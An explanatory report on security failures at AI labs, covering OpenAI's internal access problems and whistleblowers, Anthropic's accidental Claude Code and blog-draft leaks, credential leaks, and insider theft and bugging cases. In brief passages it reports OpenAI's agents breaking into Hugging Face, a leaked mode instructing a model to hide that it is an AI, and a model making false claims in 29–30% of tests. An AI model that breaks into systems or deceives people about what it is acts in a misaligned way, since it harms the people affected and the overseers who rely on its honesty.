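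Internal search tools bring similar risks. Prosecutors say the OpenAI engineer charged in October 2026 with planting a recorder had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' dealings with Saudi Arabia. Outsiders can also gain access. In July, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached the monorepo after breaking into staff members' ChatGPT accounts.

OpenAI answered each of the main complaints.

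| Complaint | Sources | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with code access could see many unrelated projects | Five | Much of the most sensitive work sits in separate, restricted repositories; the monorepo lacks some of the code and the critical details of models, including weights |
| Research documents were on GitHub and Slack, where a determined person could find them | Five | The company has restricted access to sensitive work (one of the five agrees) |
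| Nobody regularly checked the security of internal tools | Three | The company now reviews them regularly |

The sources were mostly describing the past, while OpenAI's reply mostly covers its current security. The reply is reassuring about weights but less so about algorithmic secrets. OpenAI decides which details count as "critical", and a technique that seems routine to the team that found it may be new to a competitor.

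The complaint about tools is the most relevant to what leaders know. Managers had presumably chosen the monorepo, or at least tolerated it, but researchers often altered the tools, including the sandboxes in which they stress-test new models. The three sources said that nobody consistently tested these changes for security problems. A researcher could therefore have opened a route into the company without realising, and the security team would have had no record of it.

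After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced another "internal security sprint". Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian news report, reproduces the announcement. Researchers from a start-up called Cathedral Systems will use OpenAI's models to attack its defences, and OpenAI will more than quadruple its rewards for outsiders who report critical flaws, with up to $172,000 for exceptional finds. These measures should help against break-ins but will probably do less about excessive permissions, because an engineer with a valid account can read too much without exploiting a bug.

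### The 2023 intrusion and Aschenbrenner's memo

In April 2023, OpenAI executives told staff at an all-hands meeting that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system. They also told the board, but the public did not learn of it until July 2024, when the New York Times published an account from two unnamed people familiar with the incident. According to the summary in Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade magazine, the hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems on which the company builds and keeps its models.

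*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) gives the executives' reasons for saying so little. They saw no need to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't call law enforcement because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government. OpenAI told Jackson that it had found and fixed the underlying problem. The executives may well have been right about the hacker, but a company would struggle to confirm that without help from the authorities, who can compare an intrusion with others they have seen.

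OpenAI has since told Reuters that the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company, which suggests that the hacker did not break through any barrier between projects. Reuters also reports that the hacker took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If both statements are right, those details were in channels that any employee could read.

Some employees concluded that a foreign state could do the same. The best known is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which was set up to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". In a 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he said he had considered the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed the memo to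 a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he calls a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members.

Aschenbrenner says the company's leaders told him within days that they were very unhappy about this, and that the human resources department gave him an official warning. He says someone from the department told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. He concedes that he could have been more diplomatic.

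OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. The Information, citing one unnamed person, reported that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, and that it wasn't clear what either had leaked. Aschenbrenner says his alleged leak was a document of ideas about preparing for advanced AI, including security measures. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people) by 2027 or 2028. He says colleagues shared safety ideas with outsiders all the time. The company also accused him of being unforthcoming when its investigators asked who had received the document. He says he had forgotten.

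Aschenbrenner says OpenAI explicitly told him that it was firing him, rather than giving him a warning, because it had already warned him over the memo. OpenAI told the New York Times that the dismissal was unrelated to the memo, according to *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024). The company also rejected his description of its security.

The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could sincerely have regarded the shared document as the offence and the earlier warning as a reason for a harsher penalty. Aschenbrenner would then be right that the memo led to his dismissal, and OpenAI would be right that it acted over a leak, but wrong to deny any connection to the memo. Nobody has published the dismissal papers, so outsiders can only compare his detailed recollection with the company's short denial. The detail makes his account easier to check, but he has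 an obvious interest in being believed.

The accounts also conflict on the order of events. Morris writes that the breach announced in April 2023 led Aschenbrenner to send his memo, and Reuters says that he approached the board after the theft of the GPT-4 details. But OpenAI announced the superalignment team only in July 2023, and Aschenbrenner remembers the incident as coming a few weeks after he wrote the memo. According to a correction in Patel's transcript, an item once linked at that point was not the incident he meant. Aschenbrenner may have joined OpenAI before the team was announced, or the reporters may have merged two events, which would mean that OpenAI had another serious incident in 2023 that it has never described publicly.

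### Saunders's testimony to the Senate

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, researching how people might understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024. That September he testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). In the *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he wrote that there had been "long periods of time" when flaws would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to bypass access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

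Saunders's claim is the most serious that any named insider has made about a lab's security. It concerns the models themselves, whereas the complaint about the monorepo concerns code and documents. According to press reports, OpenAI had fewer than 800 staff in late 2023, so "hundreds" would have been a large share of the company. If the flaws worked as he described, much of the engineering staff may have had effective access to GPT-4 during those periods, even if few people had been granted it.

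In his testimony, he didn't explain what the flaws were, how long each lasted, how he knew of them or when the security team found out, perhaps because a fuller description would have helped thieves. He didn't allege that anyone had exploited them. The security team may have known about the flaws and been slow to repair them, which would point to poor priorities. Or it may have discovered them late and told staff after the repair, in which case the people responsible for GPT-4 had spent months mistaken about who could steal it.

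Saunders's evidence is now almost three years old. He left OpenAI before it introduced tenting and hired its present head of security. He predicted that OpenAI would claim to be improving, and doubted that it would be ready in time for AGI. OpenAI's more recent statements about separate repositories don't contradict him, because a separate repository is an access control and he complained that engineers could have bypassed the controls.

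### Speed against security

Several of these witnesses think competition is the underlying cause. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from the country's greatest adversaries. Saunders told the Senate that the incentives to move fast apply to the entire industry, though his examples came from OpenAI. At the same hearing, Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, described "unrelenting market pressure" to outpace competitors. She was disputing the companies' case against regulation, and gave no example of a company forgoing a security measure because of that pressure.

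Aschenbrenner says managers told him that security was their top priority, but put other things first when it came to spending serious resources or accepting trade-offs for basic measures. According to Reuters, some of the employees who took their concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board had the same impression. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two employees had warned about monitoring and the company had set their warnings aside to keep a release on time. A specific case like this is better evidence than a general impression of priorities. But somebody probably asks for more time before every large release, and newspapers don't report the warnings that proved unnecessary.

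OpenAI rejects the charge. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. In August, Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive who normally oversees product development, moved engineers to security work. Anthropic has made similar transfers and delayed its next model. Both companies have given up some speed, so DePue's claim is too strong as a general rule.

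Competition also gives a lab a reason to protect its secrets, because a rival that gets them catches up sooner. But a security review delays a particular team this week, while a theft may come next year or never, and the lab may not notice it. If the thief is a foreign state, much of the harm falls on the public. A lab that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on preventing hard-to-detect thefts until a visible incident makes it reconsider.

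OpenAI's record roughly fits that pattern. It sped up its controls after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and it moved its engineers in August 2026, the month after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. David Robinson, who spent more than three years at OpenAI and left as its safety transparency lead, argues that the company fixes safety problems only once they have emerged. He made the argument in an essay for The Atlantic, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The essay is mainly about the behaviour of models, so it supports the point about theft only by analogy. Anthropic's delay fits the pattern less well, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

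Loose access may have causes other than haste. Reuters notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract researchers and partly because open discussion produces ideas. Managers who let staff read widely may be knowingly accepting the risk for those benefits. Growth also plays a part. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 and wrote about it more favourably, recalled that the staff had tripled to more than 3,000 within a year. "Everything breaks when you scale that quickly," he wrote, as quoted in The Vanguard's *Balancing Act*. An access rule that was sensible for 1,000 people who mostly knew one another may be too loose for 3,000.

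### Who speaks and who stays silent

Public testimony over-represents people with a grievance, because satisfied employees have little reason to call a reporter. Confidentiality agreements discourage everyone from speaking. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns, has collected 22 cases from AI labs and large technology companies, 16 of them anonymous. It found that in most of them, the insider had first raised the concern internally and went outside after that failed. The cases can't show how often internal warnings succeed, because an employee whose manager fixed the problem would not have become a case.

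The labs could supply the missing figures by publishing a yearly count of the security concerns staff raised and how many led to a change. Outsiders would learn far more from this than from another resignation letter. OpenAI already has a channel for raising concerns, an anonymous telephone and web "Integrity Line" that opened to staff in April 2024, and its policy forbids retaliation against people who use such channels.

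OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in late 2026. A week later, they wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff had until then been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly. This praise is more credible than a press office's because they had just lost their jobs, but it also supports their argument that they had acted within the norms of the time. Because they worked on safety, they could observe how managers responded to objections to a model's release, but they had less reason to know how managers responded to requests to lock down a repository. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about the pace of AI development, so open dissent isn't confined to people who are leaving.

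Critics and contented staff both know mainly their own part of the company. An engineer who opens a file that should have been closed to her has proved that a weakness exists, even if a thousand colleagues never noticed a problem, because each of them tried only the systems they needed for work. Critics should therefore be taken seriously when they report a weakness, but much less so on how common it is or whether it still exists. Compartmentalisation will make their evidence more limited, since a researcher on one project can't tell anyone how well the company guards the others.

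Staff accounts are also weak evidence of what leaders know. Aschenbrenner and the Reuters sources say they told executives and board members about weaknesses, so the leaders had at least heard about those. But most researchers would never see what the security team reported to the same executives, or whether it agreed with the warnings.

### Surveys of lab staff

AIWI has designed a survey with Coventry University that could reach staff who never speak to reporters. It is for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and was still collecting answers in June 2026. The core part takes five minutes and an optional extension another ten. The survey covers whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what discourages them from speaking, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they can use.

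Anonymity makes the answers hard to verify. AIWI tries to keep out impostors by including trivial questions that only industry insiders should be able to answer and by looking for contradictory responses. It also plans to monitor metadata on how people complete the form, although the same page promises "no metadata collection". Respondents needn't name their employer, and AIWI has said it won't compare companies. The sample will again be self-selected.

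AIWI lists questions about speaking up but none about who has access to what. To measure how well staff understand access, a lab would have to ask a random sample of them, including executives, to estimate how many people could open a given repository, and then compare the estimates with a full trace of who can actually open it. An outside group could write the questions, but it would need the lab to supply the correct answers.

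## Code and documents published by accident

The people who complained about OpenAI's monorepo worried that colleagues had too much permission. Code can also get out without anyone misusing a permission, because companies release products built from their private code. A repository's permissions control who can open the original but don't restrict access to copies. If a product contains more than the company intended, everyone who downloads it can access the extra material.

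Anthropic accidentally published internal material twice within a week in March 2026. It left drafts about an unreleased model where anyone could find them, then shipped the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a routine update. Outsiders know a lot about both cases because they could download the files themselves.

### From source code to package

Anthropic's engineers write Claude Code in TypeScript, a programming language, with descriptive names and comments for one another. Before a release, a program called a bundler joins the files, shortens the names, and removes the comments and unused code. The result works the same but is very hard for a person to read. Anthropic uses Bun, a set of JavaScript tools it owns, for this.

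Bundled code is also hard for the company's own staff to read. If the program crashes in the middle of an enormous line, an engineer can't tell which original file to fix. A source map matches each position in the bundled program to a position in the original files. The security company Penligent explains that the risk depends on what else the map contains. A map with only positions and file names reveals fairly little. Some maps point to original files stored elsewhere, which an outsider may or may not be able to open, and others contain the full text of the originals.

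Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which developers download JavaScript software. To publish there, a company packs up a folder and uploads it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* explains that a publisher can list either the files to leave out or the files to send, and can do a trial run that shows what the package would contain without uploading it. Listing the files to send is safer because npm then leaves out any file that nobody thought about, whereas a list of exclusions has to cover every unwanted file.

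None of this requires a breach of the repository's rules. The build system has permission to read the source code because it needs the code to make the product, and the logs would show it doing so before every release.

### Version 2.1.88

Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on 30 or 31 March 2026. Accounts differ on the date, perhaps because of time zones. The package included a 59.8 MB source map, through which anyone could obtain about 512,000 lines of TypeScript in about 1,900 files.

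Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain start-up Solayer Labs, had announced the discovery on X and posted a download link by 4:23 a.m. New York time on 31 March, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) calls Shou the first to flag it publicly, though someone else may have noticed it earlier without saying so.

Developers copied the code to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, within hours. Anthropic withdrew the package the same day, but by then users had made more than 41,000 forks (copies under their own accounts), according to a Wall Street Journal figure repeated in WeAreDevelopers' *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026).

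Anthropic then sent GitHub a takedown notice under US copyright law, and GitHub removed far more than Anthropic intended. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked* (2026), a programmer's account updated as events unfolded, reports that GitHub took down a network of 8,100 repositories because Anthropic alleged in the notice that all or most of the forks infringed copyright. Some were legitimate forks of a repository that Anthropic had made public, according to the news site NCT. Anthropic called the mass removal an accident and asked GitHub to restore everything except one repository and 96 named forks, about 1% of the total.

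By then other developers had begun rewriting the tool in different programming languages. One rewrite, Claw-Code, had more than 100,000 forks by 2 April. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas in it, so a company has a weaker claim against a rewrite than against a copy. AkitaOnRails thinks Claw-Code's legal position is weaker than its admirers assume, because its makers openly studied the leaked files.

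The security company Trend Micro found in *Weaponizing Trust Signals* that, within a day of the leak, criminals were offering fake "leaked Claude Code" downloads that installed password-stealing software. It identified 104 repositories with related names created in the week after the leak and confirmed that two of them distributed malware.

### What the code gave away

The leak did not include model weights, and Anthropic said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Some developers thought the press had exaggerated the harm. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the bundled program was already on every user's computer, with its instructions to the model in plain text. OpenAI and Google publish the source code of comparable tools on purpose.

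These are good arguments about the parts of the program Anthropic had already shipped, but the original files also contained unreleased features, which engineers had placed behind switches. When the bundler prepared a public version, it treated those switches as off and deleted the code behind them. AkitaOnRails counted 44 such switches in the leaked files. One controlled KAIROS, an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user does something else.

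The comments also contained internal test results. VentureBeat reports that the eighth version of a model codenamed Capybara made false claims 29–30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the fourth. A competitor could not have learned these figures by studying the public program. They are a small example of an algorithmic secret leaking through product code, which a lab might guard less closely than its training code.

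Some of Anthropic's defences also became public. The code could insert fake tool descriptions into the model's instructions to spoil the data of anyone using Claude Code's traffic for distillation, a trap that is less useful once rivals know about it. On the night of the leak, outside developers also announced that they had worked out how Claude Code proves to Anthropic's servers that it is genuine. AkitaOnRails attributes this to the leak, but the developer it quotes said he had extracted the method from the compiled program, which users already had, so the leaked source may only have shown people where to look.

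### What was in the map, and whether Bun was to blame

Reports disagree about whether the source map contained the code or only pointed to it. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describes a pointer to an archive in Anthropic's cloud storage. CodePawl's *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* (2026), a short post by a developer, describes a map that contained all the code. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* combines the two accounts.

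| Account | Full code inside the map | Archive in cloud storage |
|---|---|---|
| CodePawl | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Trend Micro | Yes, in a named field of the file | Mentions a public storage area, without naming its owner |
| NodeSource | Yes | Yes, Anthropic's, citing The Register |
| Axios | Not mentioned | Yes, Anthropic's |
| InfoQ | No, the map referred to code stored elsewhere | Yes, Anthropic's |

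The code was probably inside the map. Trend Micro identifies the part of the file that held it, and CodePawl lists the sizes of individual source files. (CodePawl gives the map's size as 57 MB, which is 59.8 MB converted to the larger units that many computers use.) The size is also plausible, because half a million lines averaging 40 characters would take up about 20 MB, leaving room for the table of positions and for code from other suppliers. Anthropic said the release "included some internal source code", which fits this version slightly better, although press statements are rarely that precise.

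The evidence for an archive in Anthropic's storage is weaker. SC Media's *Claude Code source code inadvertently leaked*, which summarises The Register's story, attributes the claim to Shou. Shou's post linked to a hosted archive, but VentureBeat doesn't identify the archive's owner. This is a guess, but Shou may have unpacked the map and uploaded the result, and reporters may have mistaken that copy for Anthropic's. If Anthropic did own the archive, it made a second mistake by leaving a storage area open to anyone with the address, and withdrawing the package would not have closed it.

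The other disagreement is over Bun. NodeSource blames a known Bun bug, issue 28001, which caused source maps to appear even when developers asked for a production version. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, replied that the bug affects a server for developing web pages, which Claude Code doesn't use because it runs in a terminal. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, also said the leak had nothing to do with Bun and called it "just a developer error", as quoted in *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source*.

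Anthropic employs both men and owns Bun, so they had an interest in clearing Bun of blame. But the public record supports their account. Weeks before the leak, the discussion of a proposed fix described the bug as a fault in the "frontend development server" (Bun, 2026).

Trend Micro, InfoQ and AkitaOnRails instead blame a default setting, reporting that Bun produces source maps unless configured not to. NodeSource, however, reports that production versions should have none, according to Bun's documentation. In either case, nothing removed the map before the upload, and a rule excluding map files would have prevented the leak.

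### Anthropic's explanation and the earlier leaks

Anthropic described the leak as "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The distinction is fair because nobody broke in, but it matters less to a company trying to keep its code secret.

Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this to Nolan (2026), who reported the leak in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. If nobody bypassed the safeguards, then the normal safeguards failed to stop the release of 512,000 lines of private code.

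In posts quoted by ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*, Cherny wrote that the team should have better automated a manual step in the deployment process, and that such mistakes are never an individual's fault. NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering* quotes him proposing more automation, with Claude checking the results, instead of more process.

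NineTwoThree takes this as a sign that the team still valued speed over care. But Cherny is largely right about this kind of mistake. An automated process runs every step, including one that a tired engineer might skip on the eighty-eighth release. It also repeats any wrong setting, so someone still has to check the output.

Anthropic had made the same mistake in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its source code. The company withdrew the software. According to CodePawl, one developer recovered the deleted code from the undo history of a text editor.

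The February 2025 leak is well established, but the number of further leaks is uncertain. InfoQ calls the March 2026 leak "reportedly the third instance", while Axios counts only two in all. CodePawl lists another in about September 2025 but gives no source, so that leak needs better evidence. Noqta (2026) names two versions from 2025 that contained source maps, 0.2.8 and 0.2.28, but both came before version 1.0, released in May of that year, so neither can be the September leak.

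At least one earlier leak had happened the same way, so by March 2026 somebody at Anthropic had known for over a year that the packaging tool could include the source map. Unlike a first leak, the 2026 accident can't be explained by nobody at the company knowing this. Either the company never put a lasting safeguard in place or a later change undid it. For instance, a team that switches to a new build tool may not carry over an exclusion rule whose purpose it has forgotten.

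### The codename Capybara

The leaked code contained a feature called Undercover Mode, meant to keep Anthropic's internal names out of public projects. Anthropic's employees use Claude Code to contribute to software that other people maintain, and the model writes descriptions of its changes that anyone can read. In Undercover Mode it receives instructions not to mention codenames, unreleased version numbers, internal projects or Slack channels. The mode stays on unless the program is confident that it is working in an internal repository, and employees can't force it off. (It also forbids the model to mention that it is an AI, which critics consider deceptive towards the people who receive the contributions.)

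A second safeguard covered releases. An unsigned blog post, *What Anthropic's leaked Claude Code source code has revealed*, quotes a comment about an automated check that searched the finished program for forbidden words. One of these was "capybara", a model codename that was also the name of an animal in the virtual pet feature an engineer was adding to Claude Code. The engineer wrote the word as a series of character codes so that it wouldn't appear in the program and trigger the check.

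Anthropic was therefore already checking its releases for secrets, and at least one engineer knew how the check worked. But the word "capybara" also appears in ordinary comments elsewhere in the source. If the map contained those comments, as seems likely, a search of the whole package should have found the word. The check must have skipped the map, run before the map was added or failed to stop the release. According to the comment about the check, it searched "build output", which its designer may have taken to mean only the program and not the other files shipped with it.

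The word had in any case already become public five days earlier, through the software that runs Anthropic's blog. Neither safeguard covered that.

### The drafts in Anthropic's content system

Anthropic used a content management system from an outside supplier for its blog. This is software in which a company writes and stores web pages before publishing them. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that the nearly 3,000 exposed documents had come from this system. Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, had each found the material.

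The system made uploaded files public by default and typically gave each one a web address. Uploaders had to change a setting to keep a file private. Anyone who searched the store could find the public files without a password. Staff could easily have assumed that only colleagues could see an unpublished draft, since that is what "unpublished" means in everyday use.

The documents included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, which described the model as the most powerful Anthropic had developed and warned of serious cybersecurity risks. The draft named a new tier of models Capybara and placed it above Opus, then the company's largest. Another document gave plans for a private retreat for European chief executives at an English manor house, and one file's title mentioned an employee's parental leave.

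Many of the 3,000 files were discarded banners and logos, so the leak was smaller than it sounds. Anthropic closed public access after Fortune told it about the problem, and attributed the leak to human error in configuring the system.

The default setting was a major cause. If a system makes files public until someone hides them, forgetting to change the setting causes a leak, whereas if files start out private, it only delays an announcement. A busy communications team uploading thousands of files will forget at least once. Undercover Mode had the safer default, as did the outgoing network rules that OpenAI and Anthropic describe. Labs are probably more likely to insist on safe defaults in systems they consider sensitive, and they may not think of blog software that way.

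### Who knows what a release contains

In both cases the knowledge needed to prevent the leak was spread among people with different jobs. A repository administrator knows who can read the code but may never have seen the release process. A release engineer knows how to publish a package but may not know every file the bundler creates. Bun's developers know its defaults but don't decide what Anthropic uploads. With the blog, the staff who understood why the drafts were confidential probably didn't know how the supplier's system assigned web addresses.

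A head of security could therefore have a perfect list of everyone with access to Claude Code's repository and still be surprised by what the public received. Reviewing permissions would not have helped, because they did not cause the problem. The engineers on that list also had little reason to download and unpack a product whose source code they already had.

Companies can catch these mistakes by inspecting what they release. NodeSource recommends an automatic test that stops a release if the package contains a map file. That test would have caught this leak, but it detects only a mistake that someone has already thought of. Comparing each package with the previous one would catch more unexpected mistakes. A new file of nearly 60 MB would have stood out even to a reviewer who had never heard of source maps. To catch leaks through its website, a company can regularly search its own public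 storage from a computer that isn't logged in, much as Paz and Pauwels did.

### Credentials in public code

Credentials get into public code in a similar way. A developer pastes a key into a program to test it, then forgets about it and publishes the program. Deleting the key from the next version doesn't help, because Git keeps the earlier versions. Researchers have counted only this kind of accidental publication across many AI companies, because automated tools can find the keys quickly.

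In November 2025 the cloud security company Wiz published a study of companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. Wiz confirmed that 65% of the companies it examined had leaked credentials on GitHub. Its researchers searched each company's current public code as well as old versions, deleted forks and the personal accounts of employees and contributors. One company with no public repositories had still leaked a credential. Nearly half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or received no reply.

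The personal accounts matter because an employer doesn't administer them. A security team can require checks on every repository the company owns and still miss a key in an employee's weekend project. But the 65% figure is weak evidence about the frontier labs, because most companies on the list are much smaller, Google and Meta aren't on it, and Wiz named few of the companies with leaks. The figure also counts a company with one minor key the same as a company with fifty important ones.

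GitGuardian, which like Wiz sells tools for finding such leaks, has newer figures for public GitHub code in general. It counted about 29 million new credentials in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. About 1.3 million of them were for AI services, an increase of 81%. It also found credentials in 3.2% of the code changes made with Claude Code, about twice the rate for all public changes. Claude Code may encourage carelessness, or it may attract less experienced programmers who would have made the same mistake without it.

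In May 2025, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had published a key on GitHub that gave access to unreleased models, including some apparently built to work with internal data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, an outside company, had sent the employee an automatic email warning in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. Until then, the security team apparently did not know about the exposed key.

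### Mistakes caught before release

The public record contains only the mistakes that outsiders found and disclosed. If an engineer notices a source map in a package and removes it before uploading, nobody outside the company hears about it. A lab that makes 100 packaging mistakes and catches 99 has the same public record as a lab that makes one and misses it, even though the first lab has far better checks and perhaps prepares its releases far more carelessly.

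The record is also a poor basis for comparing labs because they differ in how much software they release and how much of its source they keep private. Anthropic kept the source of Claude Code private while sending the program to a very large number of curious developers, who were likely to find any mistake within hours. OpenAI has already published the source of its equivalent tool, Codex, so it can't leak it in the same way. A lab that releases little software has fewer chances to leak something and fewer strangers checking its work. Internal release records would show how often each lab's checks stop private material from going out, and how often a person happens to notice it instead.

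## Court cases about insiders who took or sought secrets

Anthropic published the source of Claude Code by accident, but court cases mostly involve people accused of taking secrets on purpose. Court records contain details that companies rarely volunteer, such as how many files someone took, over how many months, and how the employer found out. How reliable those details are depends on the stage of the case. A complaint or an indictment sets out what one side hopes to prove. A judge may issue a temporary order without deciding whether the alleged events took place. A civil finding of theft means that a judge or jury thought it more likely than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

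### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software for its supercomputing data centres, so he had good reason to read documents about them. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the programs that make thousands of chips work as one machine. The government's list of stolen secrets doesn't include model weights.

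Prosecutors counted more than 500 files that he copied over roughly a year, or about ten a week, which is very little traffic for an engineer. Limits on outgoing data would not have helped. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, the roughly 2,000 pages he copied came to about 200 megabytes, which a connection capped at 100 megabits a second would carry in 16 seconds.

Google had software that looked for confidential material leaving its network. Prosecutors alleged that Ding evaded it by moving the text into another program and changing its format before uploading it, as TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports. Google also required approved devices and two-factor authentication, but these could not stop Ding because he was using his own account on a laptop Google had given him.

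Prosecutors said that Ding had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the colleague as an intern and says that Ding was then in China, promoting his own company. He had discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up in 2022 and was running another by early 2023. He told Google about neither start-up, and he told investors that he could reproduce Google's supercomputing system with some changes.

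In December 2023 Google received an alert about some of Ding's uploads. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, Ding told an internal investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He resigned later that month, after downloading the stolen files to his own computer, and Google then learned that he had pitched his company at an investor conference. According to the 2024 indictment, its security staff searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was about 19 months old. Google's logs had recorded his access all along, but nobody had a reason to check them until they heard about the second job.

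In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets while knowing or intending that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria later threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August. He ruled that the evidence could not show such knowledge or intent during the months of copying. Ding did not apply to a Chinese state-backed talent programme until late 2023, well after the period charged.

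Ding's seven theft convictions stand. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, and Ding asked for home confinement (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to just under a year.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that in August the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At sentencing he called it "systematic" and "brazen". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but the first should worry a security team more, because it would mean a feeble effort got past Google's monitoring for about a year.

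### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff swept an executive conference room in San Francisco and found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer on the product team, on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors have charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, and he has pleaded not guilty. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

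OpenAI believes the recorder was installed around 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). No camera covered the room at the time, but other cameras showed Alfozan nearby on several dates. He was not authorized to enter the room. Prosecutors also rely on a chatbot account linked to his wife, where someone had asked about building, hiding and encrypting such a device. On 5 October a newly fitted camera recorded him apparently looking behind the television. OpenAI had found the recorder five days earlier, although some reports describe this footage as showing him planting it. At about the same time as the footage, security staff found a second, similar recorder in his bag, according to ANI's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder*.

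OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated" and said its own AI helped identify the culprit. The board inside the recorder sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Adam Pilton, a cybersecurity adviser quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, thinks people did the main investigative work and suspects the company's account is partly marketing. The analysis began after the device was found in a search of the room.

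In October OpenAI also said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That may still be true, but it doesn't cover conversations, and the room regularly hosted talks about unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. On 23 November prosecutors told the court that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September. Some had AI-written transcripts, and he appeared to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). If prosecutors are right, he had been recording meetings for weeks before the sweep. OpenAI could not have learned this from the recorder it found, because its investigators had recovered no files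 from the memory card.

Prosecutors stress that the engineer exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join a Saudi AI initiative, and that he had a one-way flight to Riyadh booked for three days after his arrest, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. But Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026) notes that the prosecutors' filing leaves open whether the royal asked him to record anything. An engineer could plan to take a job back home in Saudi Arabia and also bug a meeting room without anyone there having ordered it.

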